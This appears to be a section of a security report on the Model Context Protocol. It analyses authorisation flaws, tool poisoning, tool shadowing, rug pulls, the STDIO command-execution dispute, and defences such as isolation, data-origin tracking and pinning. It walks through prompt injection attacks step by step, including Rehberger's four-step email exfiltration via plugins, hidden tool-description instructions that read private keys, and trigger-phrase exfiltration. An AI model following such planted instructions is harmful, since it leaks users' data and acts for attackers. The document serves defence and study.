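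Many MCP servers do not adequately check whether callers are authorised. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis on 6,137 servers and classed 2,846 (46.4%) as having insecure authorisation. Some of these servers had no checks, while others checked once and then accepted later requests from anyone. For example, a server for the messaging service Slack logged in with a powerful credential when it started and used it for every later call.

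It is hard to know how much danger the 46.4% represents. The paper classes only 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those 737 would raise the insecure share to 53%. But a server that runs on one person's laptop and accepts requests only from that person's assistant can often reuse a login safely. Huang and colleagues found a much more serious kind of flaw in a much smaller share of projects. Of the 87 popular MCP-related projects they examined, eight had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

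The fix is to check the caller's permission on every call. Some developers instead leave a sensitive tool off the list shown to ordinary users, but PortSwigger warns that this does not stop those users from calling it.

Checking every call has become more important since the July 2026 version of MCP, which no longer has sessions to link one request to the next. A server that needs to keep track of, say, a shopping basket now issues a string called a state handle, and the client returns it with later requests. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that anyone who can read or insert this string in the conversation can exploit it. MCP's *Security Best Practices* addresses part of this concern by forbidding servers to treat a handle as proof of identity, but it only recommends that they tie each handle to a particular user. A server that doesn't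 do so could correctly identify one customer and then open another customer's basket.

### Tokens that permit too much

After a user logs in and agrees to give a program access, a service usually issues an access token, a string that the program presents instead of a password. A well-made token is valid for only one server and permits only certain actions, called its scopes. Some MCP servers accept a token meant for a different service and forward it unchanged to the system behind them. That system may then accept the token as if the MCP server had checked it. The MCP rules forbid this practice, known as token passthrough, and require servers to reject any token not issued for them.

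A server can also obtain a valid token without the user's consent. Suppose an MCP server connects many client programs to one outside service, which identifies them all as a single client. After a user approves access once, the service may record the approval in a browser cookie and stop asking. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the service skips its consent page, and the attacker receives access as that user. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires such servers to keep their own record of which clients each user has approved, and to ask for the user's consent before contacting the outside service.

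Even with proper consent, a token may permit far more than the task requires. The NSA guidance describes an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub to which users gave blanket access. A malicious or compromised tool could read code from a user's private repositories and publish it in a public one. MCP recommends that clients start with permission for low-risk reading and request more only when an operation needs it. But if a server does not specify which scopes it needs at first, clients request every scope it lists. Users of a carelessly written server may therefore grant it all of them at once.

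Broad and shared credentials also make it harder to find out who asked for what. In the helpdesk example, the log would show the service account's name beside all 10,000 records. With per-user permissions, it would show the support worker's name, even though the worker never asked for the records. To find out what happened, an investigator would also need the model's request and the text of the ticket. According to the NSA, many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal details.

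Even a narrow, properly issued token does not show why the model made a request. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The assistant passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not mention that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential from a recognised caller and cannot detect that the instruction came from an email.

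## Failures of isolation between tools that share one context

A tool that accepts only narrow inputs and acts with exactly the right permissions can still do harm because of the other tools connected beside it. All the tools' descriptions and results share one context, where nothing enforces the difference between instructions and data. Developers can mark a passage as untrusted, or train a model to give tool results less weight than the user's requests, but these measures only reduce the chance that the model will follow a stranger's instructions.

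ChatGPT's plugins were not isolated from one another. Browsers and phones once had a similar problem. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) point out in *IsolateGPT* that browsers now run different websites in separate processes, and that phones keep apps apart and let them communicate only through defined channels.

### How ChatGPT plugins interfered with each other

Iqbal and colleagues read the configuration files and interface descriptions of the 268 plugins in their 2023 evaluation. When a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks on their list, they installed it and talked to ChatGPT with it enabled. One was AMZPRO, which helped people write product descriptions for Amazon. The plugin's own description included an instruction for ChatGPT to always reply in English. With AMZPRO enabled but not in use, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even when the user wrote in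 Urdu.

Expedia's plugin included an instruction for ChatGPT to use it for any question about travel. When the researchers also enabled two rival travel plugins, ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which one they preferred. In another test, the user asked to shop with a plugin called Tira, and ChatGPT sent the request to a different company's plugin that covered the same shop.

Iqbal and colleagues counted 14 plugins that could capture requests on a whole topic, 12 that could take requests meant for another plugin, and six that could take over the session as AMZPRO did. Each group was a small share of the store, and the counts measure what plugins could do, not attacks on real users. AMZPRO's developer may simply have wanted English product descriptions.

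Tools can also interfere with each other by accident. Wu and colleagues built a fiction-writing tool with instructions for the model to be imaginative and a medical tool with instructions for it to be objective. When a user who had both tools reported fatigue and pain, the response mixed a diagnosis with a story about a mysterious entity called Fatigue.

### One tool's output triggers another

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT steal a user's email. Willison called it the first working example he had seen of prompt injection taking private data through ChatGPT plugins. The attack needed two plugins, WebPilot, which fetched web pages, and Zapier, which could act in the user's mail account. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog, sets out the steps:

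1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page, and WebPilot returns the page's text, which includes instructions from the attacker.
2. The model follows the instructions and asks Zapier for the latest email. Zapier has the user's permission to read mail, so it returns the message.
3. The model summarises the email and adds the summary to the end of a web address that the attacker controls.
4. The model asks WebPilot to fetch that address, and the request delivers the summary to the attacker's server.

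Each plugin did what it was built to do, with permissions the user had granted, and ChatGPT was the confused deputy. Anyone who could add text to the page could plant the instructions, even without owning it. Rehberger called the technique cross-plugin request forgery, after an older attack in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site.

Zapier responded by requiring users to confirm such requests while logged in. Without the login requirement, an attacker could use injected text to instruct ChatGPT to follow the confirmation link in the user's place.

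Rehberger then looked for other plugins with similar powers. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that 51 of 445 approved plugins used OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize one service to act for them on another. He tried a few of these and found more that were vulnerable to the same attack. Through one of them, Chat with Code, a malicious page could make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public.

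The same plugin later caused a problem apparently without an attacker. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* reports that a user who had Chat with Code enabled alongside a link-reading plugin found that ChatGPT had unexpectedly created a GitHub issue. OpenAI removed Chat with Code a few hours after the story reached the front page of the forum Hacker News.

### Hidden instructions in a tool's description

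Rehberger's attack starts only when the user opens a malicious page, but a tool's description is in the context as soon as the user connects the server. In *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Invariant Labs, which sells security software for AI agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for hiding instructions in these descriptions.

The company's demonstration used a tool that adds two numbers. The tool had a third field for text, and its description contained instructions for the model to read a private key and a configuration file from the user's machine, put their contents in that field, and not mention it. The assistant in the code editor Cursor followed these instructions when the user asked for a sum. It read the files with the user's own permissions and passed their contents as an argument to the tool, which never opened the files itself. Cursor showed the user an approval dialog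 before the call, but the dialog hid the key.

A hidden instruction can also stay inactive until a trigger appears. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gives the example of a poisoned tool description that has no effect until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then sends the attacker the whole conversation so far. An attacker could instead choose a trigger that marks valuable data, such as the format of an access key. Someone who tests such a tool for a few minutes would probably notice nothing wrong.

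Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven host applications protect their users from this by connecting them to a malicious server in November 2025. They tried four poisoned descriptions on each application and graded the outcome as safe, partial or unsafe. The results were published in March 2026 in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*.

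| Hidden instruction | Claude Desktop | Cursor | Cline | Continue | Gemini CLI | Claude Code | Langflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read private files | safe | unsafe | safe | safe | partial | partial | partial |
| Log the user's tool calls | partial | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | safe | partial |
| Show a disguised link | safe | unsafe | safe | partial | safe | safe | safe |
| Download and run a script | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | partial |

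Sixteen of the 28 results were safe, but the applications' own protections contributed little to this. Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only partly. Claude Desktop, one of the five, did well mainly because the model refused to follow the hidden instructions. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that no clickable link could appear.

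Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their data only partly support this. Cursor, which failed every test, ran its default selection of models, while Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results differed among those three, but none was unsafe. Each combination has a single grade, so the table cannot show how often an attack would work if repeated. All the versions are now more than a year old, so the table is more useful for seeing where the protection came from than for judging which product is safest today.

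Demonstrations like these do not show how common poisoned tools are. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the public code of 14,353 servers listed in MCP's official registry and found no overt case. This is only partly reassuring, because the scanner looked for known patterns and extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Kraishan also did not run any of the servers, and a remote server can send a description that appears nowhere in its published code. An earlier survey of 1,899 servers, cited by Huang and colleagues, reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. The gap is probably due more to how the studies defined and detected poisoning than to which servers they examined.

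### One tool's description changes how another is used

A poisoned tool description can contain instructions about a different tool. In a second experiment from the same notification, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and a hostile one with a tool for adding numbers. The hostile tool's description included an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address, supposedly for technical reasons. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, Cursor sent the message to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The attack works without a call to the hostile tool, so a log of tool calls contains only the trusted one.

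The WhatsApp experiment that the NSA guidance describes also comes from Invariant Labs (*WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, April 2025). The hostile tool offered a fact of the day, but its description contained instructions for the model to change the recipient of every WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and to include the user's earlier chats in the text. The model therefore sent the stolen messages through WhatsApp itself, and WhatsApp's encryption did not protect them because the attacker was the recipient.

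Sandboxing the hostile server would not have prevented this either. A sandbox would have kept the server's code away from the user's files, but that code did nothing harmful. The user had to approve the message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The chat history was on the same line, far enough to the right that the user would have had to scroll to see it.

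Invariant Labs later repeated the attack without a hostile server. The attacker instead sent the user a WhatsApp message containing the instructions, which entered the context when the assistant listed recent chats. The assistant then leaked the user's contacts. This version was harder to get working. The company suggests that models may treat a tool's results as less authoritative than its description, which would make descriptions the more dangerous place for hostile text.

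### A tool changes after the user approves it

Security researchers call the switch of descriptions in the first WhatsApp experiment a rug pull. It worked because the clients did not tell users when a description changed. One of the protocol's optional clauses concerns such a notice, and a later section covers a study of those clauses.

Kraishan's census of the MCP registry gives some idea of how often servers change. The registry is a public list where developers publish servers under fixed names. In August 2026 it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, going back to September 2025. Only 8,900 servers had more than one version, and all the percentages below refer to those. Kraishan compared each version's description, required software packages, and web addresses for remote services with those of the previous version.

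Of these servers, 51.1% changed something they advertised, and 40.6% made at least one silent change, keeping the same names and identifiers while changing the description or the destination. A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) moved a remote service to a different host under the same registry name. Someone who had already installed one of those servers would be sending data to the new host without any notice from the protocol.

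The first two figures are less alarming than they sound. 36.4% of the servers had a rewritten description, which counts as a silent change even if the developer only corrected a spelling mistake. The median server that changed did so on the day it was first published, which looks more like tidying up than an attacker waiting to gain trust. Kraishan does not claim that the 370 moves were malicious and thinks most were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

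The census also misses the most important change, which is a change to the tool definitions that the model reads. The registry does not store these definitions, so a server can rewrite all of them without the registry recording it, and Kraishan could measure only the metadata around the tools.

Servers with silent changes had nearly three times higher odds of a serious scanner finding in their code than servers without them. Kraishan suspects that careless development causes both. The ratio is a rough estimate, because a manual check confirmed only 56% of a sample of the scanner's findings.

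### Separate execution for each tool

The most direct fix is to separate the tools' contexts. IsolateGPT, which Wu and colleagues built, gives each tool its own instance of the model with its own context and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses a tool and passes it the data it needs, with the user's permission. A tool that needs another tool sends its request through the hub in a fixed format. Ordinary code carries these messages, so there is no model at that point for injected text to manipulate.

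In one test, a user wanted to compare fares from two ride-hailing tools, one of which included an instruction for the model to add $10 to the other's fare. The attack worked in a baseline system where the tools shared one context, but it failed in IsolateGPT because the model instance that received the instruction never handled the other tool's fare.

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 prepared attacks. In the shared system, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, an attack can reach another tool or the hub's data only if the user allows it, and 7.6% of the attacks triggered a permission request, always with a warning. The success rate therefore lies between zero and 7.6%, depending on how users respond. A later section examines how far anyone should rely on those responses.

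Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT solved the same benchmark tasks as the shared system and that the extra time was under 30% for three-quarters of the queries. That figure understates the delay for queries that use several tools, because 42 of the 103 test queries used no tool and were hardly slower. Queries with one tool took 39 seconds instead of 32, and those with several tools took 65 seconds instead of 30. When tools had to work together, queries took 49 seconds instead of 25. Isolation therefore adds the most time when several tools are in use, which is also when it is needed. These times exclude any wait for the user to grant permissions, because the researchers had the system grant them all automatically.

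On a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. The researchers used an early version of GPT-4 and had not tuned their prototype for speed, so absolute costs would be far lower today. The ratio might fall too, but each tool would still need its own model calls.

Isolation also makes the tools less convenient. In another test, a user gave a medical tool their contact details and health history, then asked a travel tool to book a flight. The shared system passed everything to the travel tool, including the fact that the user had had heart surgery. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first, and the user refused, so the travel tool had to ask for their name and email address again. Wu and colleagues consider this inconvenience necessary.

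Isolating tools from each other does not stop an attack that stays inside one tool, and Wu and colleagues left such attacks out of scope. For example, a hostile WhatsApp message can make the assistant misuse the same WhatsApp tool without involving any other tool. IsolateGPT would still ask the user before sending a message, but this approval step is separate from isolation.

### Tracking where data came from

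A second approach keeps the tools in one context but records the origin of every piece of data. Software can then check whether text from a given source is allowed to influence a given action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, traces the idea to 1970s research on controlling how information flows in computers.

One such system, CaMeL, makes its plan from the user's request alone, before any outside text can influence it. If the user in Rehberger's example asks for a summary of a web page, the plan is to fetch the page and summarise it. Text from the page may end up in the summary, but it cannot add a step that reads the user's mail.

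FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), attaches labels to data instead. One label records how far to trust the source, and another records who may see the content. Anything the model derives from the data inherits the labels. Before each tool call, fixed rules check the labels and can, for example, block an email if untrusted text influenced the request. As *APPA* (2026) explains, FIDES can also hide untrusted text from the planning model and send questions about that text to a separate, quarantined model.

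Isolation is difficult because people often want outside text to influence what an assistant does next. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks listed in a colleague's email, the email has to determine the steps, and a strict system will refuse. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an assistant built on similar principles that could do some classes of task only when its defences were softened.

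*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how much security policies reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks for testing assistants, using GPT-4o. When nobody was attacking it, the assistant completed 83.7% of tasks with AgentDojo's own simple defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. A policy based on where data came from reduced this to 62.5%, and FIDES's policy to 33.2%, which a company using the assistant to save time would be unlikely to accept.

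Better models reduce the loss. In the FIDES paper's tests on travel tasks, the completion rate rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model, because o1 made better use of the tools for handling hidden data. Both models are old, and current ones may lose much less. But they can't remove the loss entirely, because some tasks require following instructions in a stranger's text.

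According to *PACE* (2026), a system called RTBAS asks the user for confirmation when it cannot establish automatically that a call is safe. Tracking also depends on correct labels. A planner has to read the tools' descriptions to determine which tools it can use, so if the system labels every description as trusted, a poisoned one can still influence the plan.

### Pinning descriptions

Pinning is meant to stop rug pulls. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its description, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. Before using the tool again, the client recomputes the hash and stops if the two differ. Invariant Labs recommended pinning in April 2025, and its *Introducing MCP-Scan* announced a scanner that looks for rug pulls and poisoned descriptions. Kraishan recommends that clients also pin the host of a remote service and the exact software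 package, and ask for the user's consent again if the host changes.

Pinning does not protect against a description that was malicious from the start. It also fails when a remote server changes its behaviour but not its description, because the code runs on somebody else's machine. But pinning takes much less work than the other two repairs, and it would have interrupted the first WhatsApp attack when the description changed.

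The drawback is that legitimate updates also stop working until somebody approves them. Neither Invariant Labs nor Kraishan measured how much this would inconvenience users, but the census results suggest it could be considerable. Among servers that changed their listings, the median gap between changed versions was one day. If tool descriptions change anywhere near as often, users will see so many approval requests that they stop reading them. A company could have an administrator review the changes instead, but it would have to run older versions during the review.

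### Why no single author may own the flaw

After Rehberger's first attack, Zapier fixed the problem in its own plugin, but every other plugin with access to private data remained exposed until its developer made a similar fix. OpenAI put the responsibility on those developers by announcing that it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, although Rehberger found that the store did not seem to enforce this. He thought OpenAI could solve the problem for all plugins with a single fix inside ChatGPT. He contacted the company at least four times and got little response.

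In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a question on OpenAI's forum, Saif asked what OpenAI was doing about the attack and what plugin developers should do in the meantime. Zapier's solution was to send users to its website to approve each request, which he felt made the product worse to use.

When Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that users and plugins were at risk as well. The developer of at least one plugin had already reported its issue to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI had not done so.

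OpenAI's position has some merit, because a plugin's developer knows which actions are dangerous and can ask for confirmation of those. But the developer cannot see the other tools in the conversation or the text that led to a request. In the shadowing experiment, the email server received a well-formed request to send a message to a valid address. Only the host had both the user's words and the hostile description, so only the host could have detected the conflict between them.

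OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) describes an ordinary flaw in a similar tool. A WhatsApp MCP server accepted requests on the user's machine without checking who sent them, which let other programs send messages and steal files. The flaw was in one program, and its developers fixed it in version 0.2.1. It has a CVE identifier and a severity score of 7.7. The attack by Invariant Labs, by contrast, does not depend on any mistake in the WhatsApp server. A new version of that server could at most add a clearer confirmation step, and the next hostile description could target a different tool.

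## Tools that run with the user's own powers: the dispute over MCP's STDIO transport

A local MCP server is an ordinary program. Even if it is isolated from other tools, it can do anything on the machine that its user can do, unless somebody restricts it. Hosts usually start local servers through MCP's STDIO transport, which runs whatever command is in a configuration entry. In April 2026 the company OX Security publicly called this a critical flaw in MCP itself. Anthropic had declined to change it and, Tom's Hardware reported, had told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected".

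### What a local tool can reach

Desktop operating systems grant most permissions to user accounts rather than to individual programs. If a programmer installs a local server that converts currencies, it only needs to contact one website for exchange rates, but it starts with all the programmer's rights. It could start other programs, read source code and private keys, and send what it finds anywhere on the internet. It could also connect to databases and internal company services that trust requests from that machine. The security company Cantina says that browser sessions, cloud credentials and the tokens used by automated build systems are also within reach. Stolen credentials can do the most lasting damage, because a copied cloud key still works after the programmer deletes the server.

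A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or container software enforces on a program. An operator could give the currency converter's server access to only one empty folder and one website, stop it from starting other programs and withhold all credentials. These limits apply even if the server's code is hostile, unless the sandbox has a flaw. They are harder to set for a tool that does more. A server that edits a software project must be able to write to the project's files, and some of those files contain commands that other programs will run later.

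A sandboxed server can still influence the model through its text, as in the WhatsApp attack and as NHIMG's *How do sandboxed MCP servers still create security risk?* points out. It can also use the computer's processing power. Some vendors told OX Security that their products ran commands safely inside a sandbox. OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* accepted that this protected other users' data, but noted that an attacker could still mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic at the vendor's expense.

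MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that most developers use to add the protocol to their programs, do not include a sandbox for STDIO servers. MCP's security policy leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. According to the policy, a malicious server can already run any code because the client has started it. The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), nevertheless lists isolation failures as a threat category, separate from its categories for unchecked input and for badly designed trust boundaries and privileges.

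### How STDIO starts a server

STDIO is short for standard input and output, the channels that programs on one machine can use to exchange text. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the host launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages over these channels. The foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, took over MCP from Anthropic in December 2025.

To launch a server, the host needs the name of a program and any arguments to give it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives an example of the intended use, in which the program is Python and the argument is the name of a file containing the server's code. The SDK passes both to the operating system, which starts the program. The client can send its first MCP message only after that. If the program is not an MCP server, the client reports an error, but by then the program has already run, and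 a command that deletes files would have deleted them.

The security blog flyingpenguin, in its *Ox Security Report*, calls this "Execute first, validate second" and considers it indefensible. But a client can't get an answer from a program that isn't running, so some version of this order is unavoidable. A check before launch would have to examine something other than the program's answer, such as its name, its publisher's signature or a hash of its code. Running the program before checking it also does no harm when the right person has chosen the command.

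| Who chooses the command | Where it runs | What that person gains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, in the application's code | Wherever the application runs | Nothing new |
| A user, in the settings on their own laptop | That laptop | Nothing new |
| A visitor to a web application | The operator's server | The application's powers on that server |
| An attacker whose text an assistant follows | The user's computer | The user's powers on that computer |

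Someone who can edit the settings on their own laptop can usually open a terminal and run the same command. A visitor to a website normally can't run commands on the website's server. If the application passes the visitor's text to the SDK as a command, the visitor can run programs on that server, often with access to other customers' data. In the fourth case, a form of prompt injection, the assistant writes the attacker's command into its own configuration file, and the host then runs it as though the user had added a server.

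The SDK does the same thing in all four cases, because it receives the command as plain text with no record of who wrote it. Cantina reproduces the relevant code from the Python and TypeScript SDKs, which takes a program name, arguments and a few settings and creates the process directly. The TypeScript code doesn't use a shell. This prevents the common attack of adding a second command to a harmless one, but an attacker who can choose the first command can still run a harmful program.

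### What OX found in products built on MCP

OX's researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that lets users add their own STDIO servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, any command they entered ran on the server, even when no MCP server started. They suspected the adapter that GPT Researcher uses to connect LangChain to MCP, but traced the behaviour to MCP's own SDK. They then made more than 30 disclosures to the makers of products that use it.

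OX Security's April announcement, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, listed ten CVEs. By August the advisory covered 17 products, 12 of them with a CVE. The five without one were LangFlow, Letta and three products OX had not named.

LangFlow is an open-source program for building AI applications, owned by IBM. Users could add STDIO servers on its settings page, and anyone who could reach that page could get a session token without logging in. LangFlow's makers expected people to run it on private laptops, where this would matter little, but OX found more than 915 copies open to the public internet, where any visitor could have taken over the machine. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers, who first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

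Letta is a platform for building AI agents with long-term memory. Its web page offered only network connections to MCP servers, but the software behind the page also accepted STDIO. The researchers logged in, captured the request their browser sent when they tested a connection, and changed its type to STDIO. Letta's production servers then ran their command. OX found the same flaw in DocsGPT, an assistant for searching documents. Both companies fixed their hosted services, but only DocsGPT's flaw received a CVE (CVE-2026-26015).

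Flowise, another program for building AI applications, had tried to prevent this. It accepted only certain commands and removed special characters from the input. But it permitted npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages and has an option that runs any other command. OX put its command in that option and got past the filter in one step. The container version of mcp-shell, described earlier, had a similar weakness. Upsonic, a framework for building agents, had the same gap as Flowise, and its developers responded by adding a warning.

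Prompt injection could lead to the same result in the Windsurf code editor, whose assistant could edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. In OX's attack, the user copies a harmless-looking prompt from a website into the editor. When Windsurf opens the site itself, the site returns a different page containing hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and adds a server to the file, and Windsurf immediately runs the command in the new entry. OX calls the attack "zero-click" because the user never approves the change, although the user does have to copy the prompt. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2026-30615.

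OX also reported this problem in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but none of these reports led to a CVE. Each assistant asks the user at least once before changing the file, and their makers did not count an approved change as a vulnerability. Cursor had previously accepted a closely related report. In an advisory that Cantina describes, prompt injection could make Cursor's assistant add a server without approval, and the company responded by requiring approval. User approval therefore determined whether the behaviour counted as a flaw, even though OX found that users could approve the change without knowing what the new entry would do.

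In April, OX marked three of the ten recorded flaws as patched, one as having a warning and six, including Windsurf's, only as reported. DocsGPT, whose flaw was among those marked as patched, had fixed its own website, but OX's advisory still listed the latest downloadable version as vulnerable, so people who ran their own copies remained exposed.

### How many systems were at risk

OX's announcement cites more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. According to flyingpenguin, the MCP Python SDK accounted for 73 million of the downloads, LiteLLM (a gateway to many language models) for 57 million and FastMCP (a popular framework for building servers) for 22 million. The total counts some installations twice, because installing FastMCP also installs the SDK it is built on. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every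 downstream app unauthenticated RCE* notes that automated builds and copies of package registries also inflate such counts, and treats the total as an unverified estimate.

More importantly, a download puts people at risk only if an outsider can choose the command. A developer who installs the SDK and always starts the same server is in the first row of the table. OX's strongest evidence is therefore the named products in which outsiders could choose the command, including six live platforms where the researchers ran commands. OX looked for products whose developers had made this mistake and did not report how many had avoided it, so its research does not show how common the mistake is.

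OX also has a commercial interest in the finding. Its April announcement ends by describing new features in OX's own products that detect this pattern in customers' code. That is a reason to be cautious about the headline numbers, but the flaws in the affected products do not depend on those numbers.

### Who should check the command

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to OX's full report, as quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain replied that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input, and FastMCP's maintainers pointed out that the specification requires STDIO to start a subprocess. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that the "secure default" wording reached the public only through OX. It reports that Anthropic had issued no public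 statement of its own and had explicitly put only the word "expected" on the record.

ITPro quotes another reply to OX, in which Anthropic rejects the report because the user must give "explicit user permission for the file change". This makes sense for a coding assistant that asks before it edits its list of servers, but it doesn't address LangFlow, where the person adding the server would be the attacker. OX had combined several situations, including these two, under one name.

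Anthropic's position is strongest on the SDK. Developers write MCP servers in many languages and store them in many places, so the SDK has no obvious way to recognise a legitimate command. The developer of a web application, however, knows whether the command came from a configuration file or from a stranger. According to the bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Anthropic's defenders mainly argue that a universal standard should be flexible and place few limits on what developers build.

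OX answered, according to ITPro, that "Developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them cannot each be expected to discover the danger. The flaw's history gives this some support. OX's advisory lists five earlier CVEs that other researchers had obtained for the same kind of problem, including one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers. If the people closest to the protocol can make this mistake, a warning in the documentation is unlikely to prevent it elsewhere.

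Whether the SDK could prevent it depends on the change. OX proposed four:

- The SDK would start only servers described in a manifest, a file that states in advance what to run, and would no longer accept arbitrary commands.
- It would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to set an explicit "dangerous mode" flag before using commands that can vary.
- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

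Blocking programs by name would probably achieve little. Python and npx can run almost anything, and blocking them would disable a large share of ordinary MCP servers. Flowise's filter failed for this reason, so the case that flyingpenguin presents as the best evidence against Anthropic is also evidence against one of OX's own remedies. A list works better if each entry contains the complete command, including its arguments. Cantina recommends that users pick an approved server from a catalogue and that the platform look up the command. OX's technical post suggests something similar, with developers preparing the commands and users choosing among them. This would have protected LangFlow, but it would frustrate a programmer who wants to test a newly written server.

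The flag is more practical. A developer could still set it and pass a stranger's text to the SDK, but would at least have to notice the danger, and a reviewer could search a company's code for every use of the flag. Requiring it would break existing applications with variable commands until developers changed them. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggests the problem isn't easy to fix without breaking functionality. That is true of the stricter proposals, but a flag could begin as a warning and become compulsory later.

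### Is it any different from installing a package?

Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of ARMO, another security company, wrote the most detailed defence of MCP. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, Hirschberg (2026) accepts that OX's research and the CVEs are real. He objects to calling the cause a flaw in MCP, because programmers' tools have long run commands from configuration files. Jupyter, a program widely used for data analysis, has used a file format very similar to MCP's since about 2015. Visual Studio Code can run a command from a project's configuration on the user's machine when the user opens the project's folder. npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, lets a package run a script during installation.

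Hirschberg explains the distinction with an example from Git. Git runs scripts called hooks from a particular folder, and nobody considers that a vulnerability. But in 2024, a flaw let a malicious project place a script in that folder while someone was copying the project. The flaw received a CVE with a severity score of 9.0 because untrusted input had crossed a boundary to reach the hooks. By the same reasoning, the vulnerabilities were in LangFlow and Windsurf rather than in MCP.

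The example works against the title of his post, though, because `git clone` is supposed to copy a project without running its code, which is why Git's developers had something to fix. Installing an npm package is a better comparison, but it is also risky. Hirschberg himself notes that a worm called Shai-Hulud used npm's installation scripts to spread through more than 795 packages in late 2025. Programmers have long accepted this kind of risk, so their continued use of such tools is not evidence that the risk is small.

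He also proposes judging each tool by its trust gate, the check that a configuration file must pass before its commands run. He rates MCP's gate as medium because Claude Desktop and Cursor ask the user to approve each server and then need a restart. But the two applications add those checks themselves. Windsurf used the same STDIO transport and ran the new command without asking the user. A developer who builds on the SDK can launch programs with it but must add the gate separately.

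Hirschberg prefers the approach of direnv, a tool that loads settings for a project. Direnv pins each approved file and asks for approval again after any edit. This would have interrupted the attack on Windsurf, because the assistant's edit would have triggered a new request. An approval step protects people only when the person who approves the command is the one it could harm, so it would not have helped LangFlow, where the attacker would have answered the request.

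The comparison with packages fits well with another OX experiment, in which researchers submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 MCP marketplaces and nine accepted it. Someone who installs a hostile server from a marketplace runs hostile code, however carefully the SDK checks the command that starts it. Signed manifests would help identify the publisher but would not show whether the code was safe.

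Hirschberg concedes that coding assistants can now write configuration files themselves after reading a stranger's web page, whereas the older formats were designed on the assumption that a person would look at such a file before a program ran it. He considers this a problem for all such tools, not Anthropic in particular, and recommends running assistants in sandboxes where they cannot write to sensitive folders. He also advises monitoring which programs start which others, which is a use for the kind of security software that ARMO, like OX, sells.

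### What has changed since

MCP's documentation has changed more than its software. After OX's first report, Anthropic revised its security policy to recommend caution with STDIO adapters, which flyingpenguin criticised as a change to a document and not to the code. On 31 March 2026, about two weeks before OX published, MCP's maintainers wrote in their meeting notes that "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution". Cantina, which found the notes, also points to a formal requirement that clients offering one-click installation of local servers show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's approval before running it.

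This requirement helps laptop users who install a server without reading the details. It helps much less in a hosted application, where the user who sees the warning may be the attacker and the operator whose server is at risk doesn't see it.

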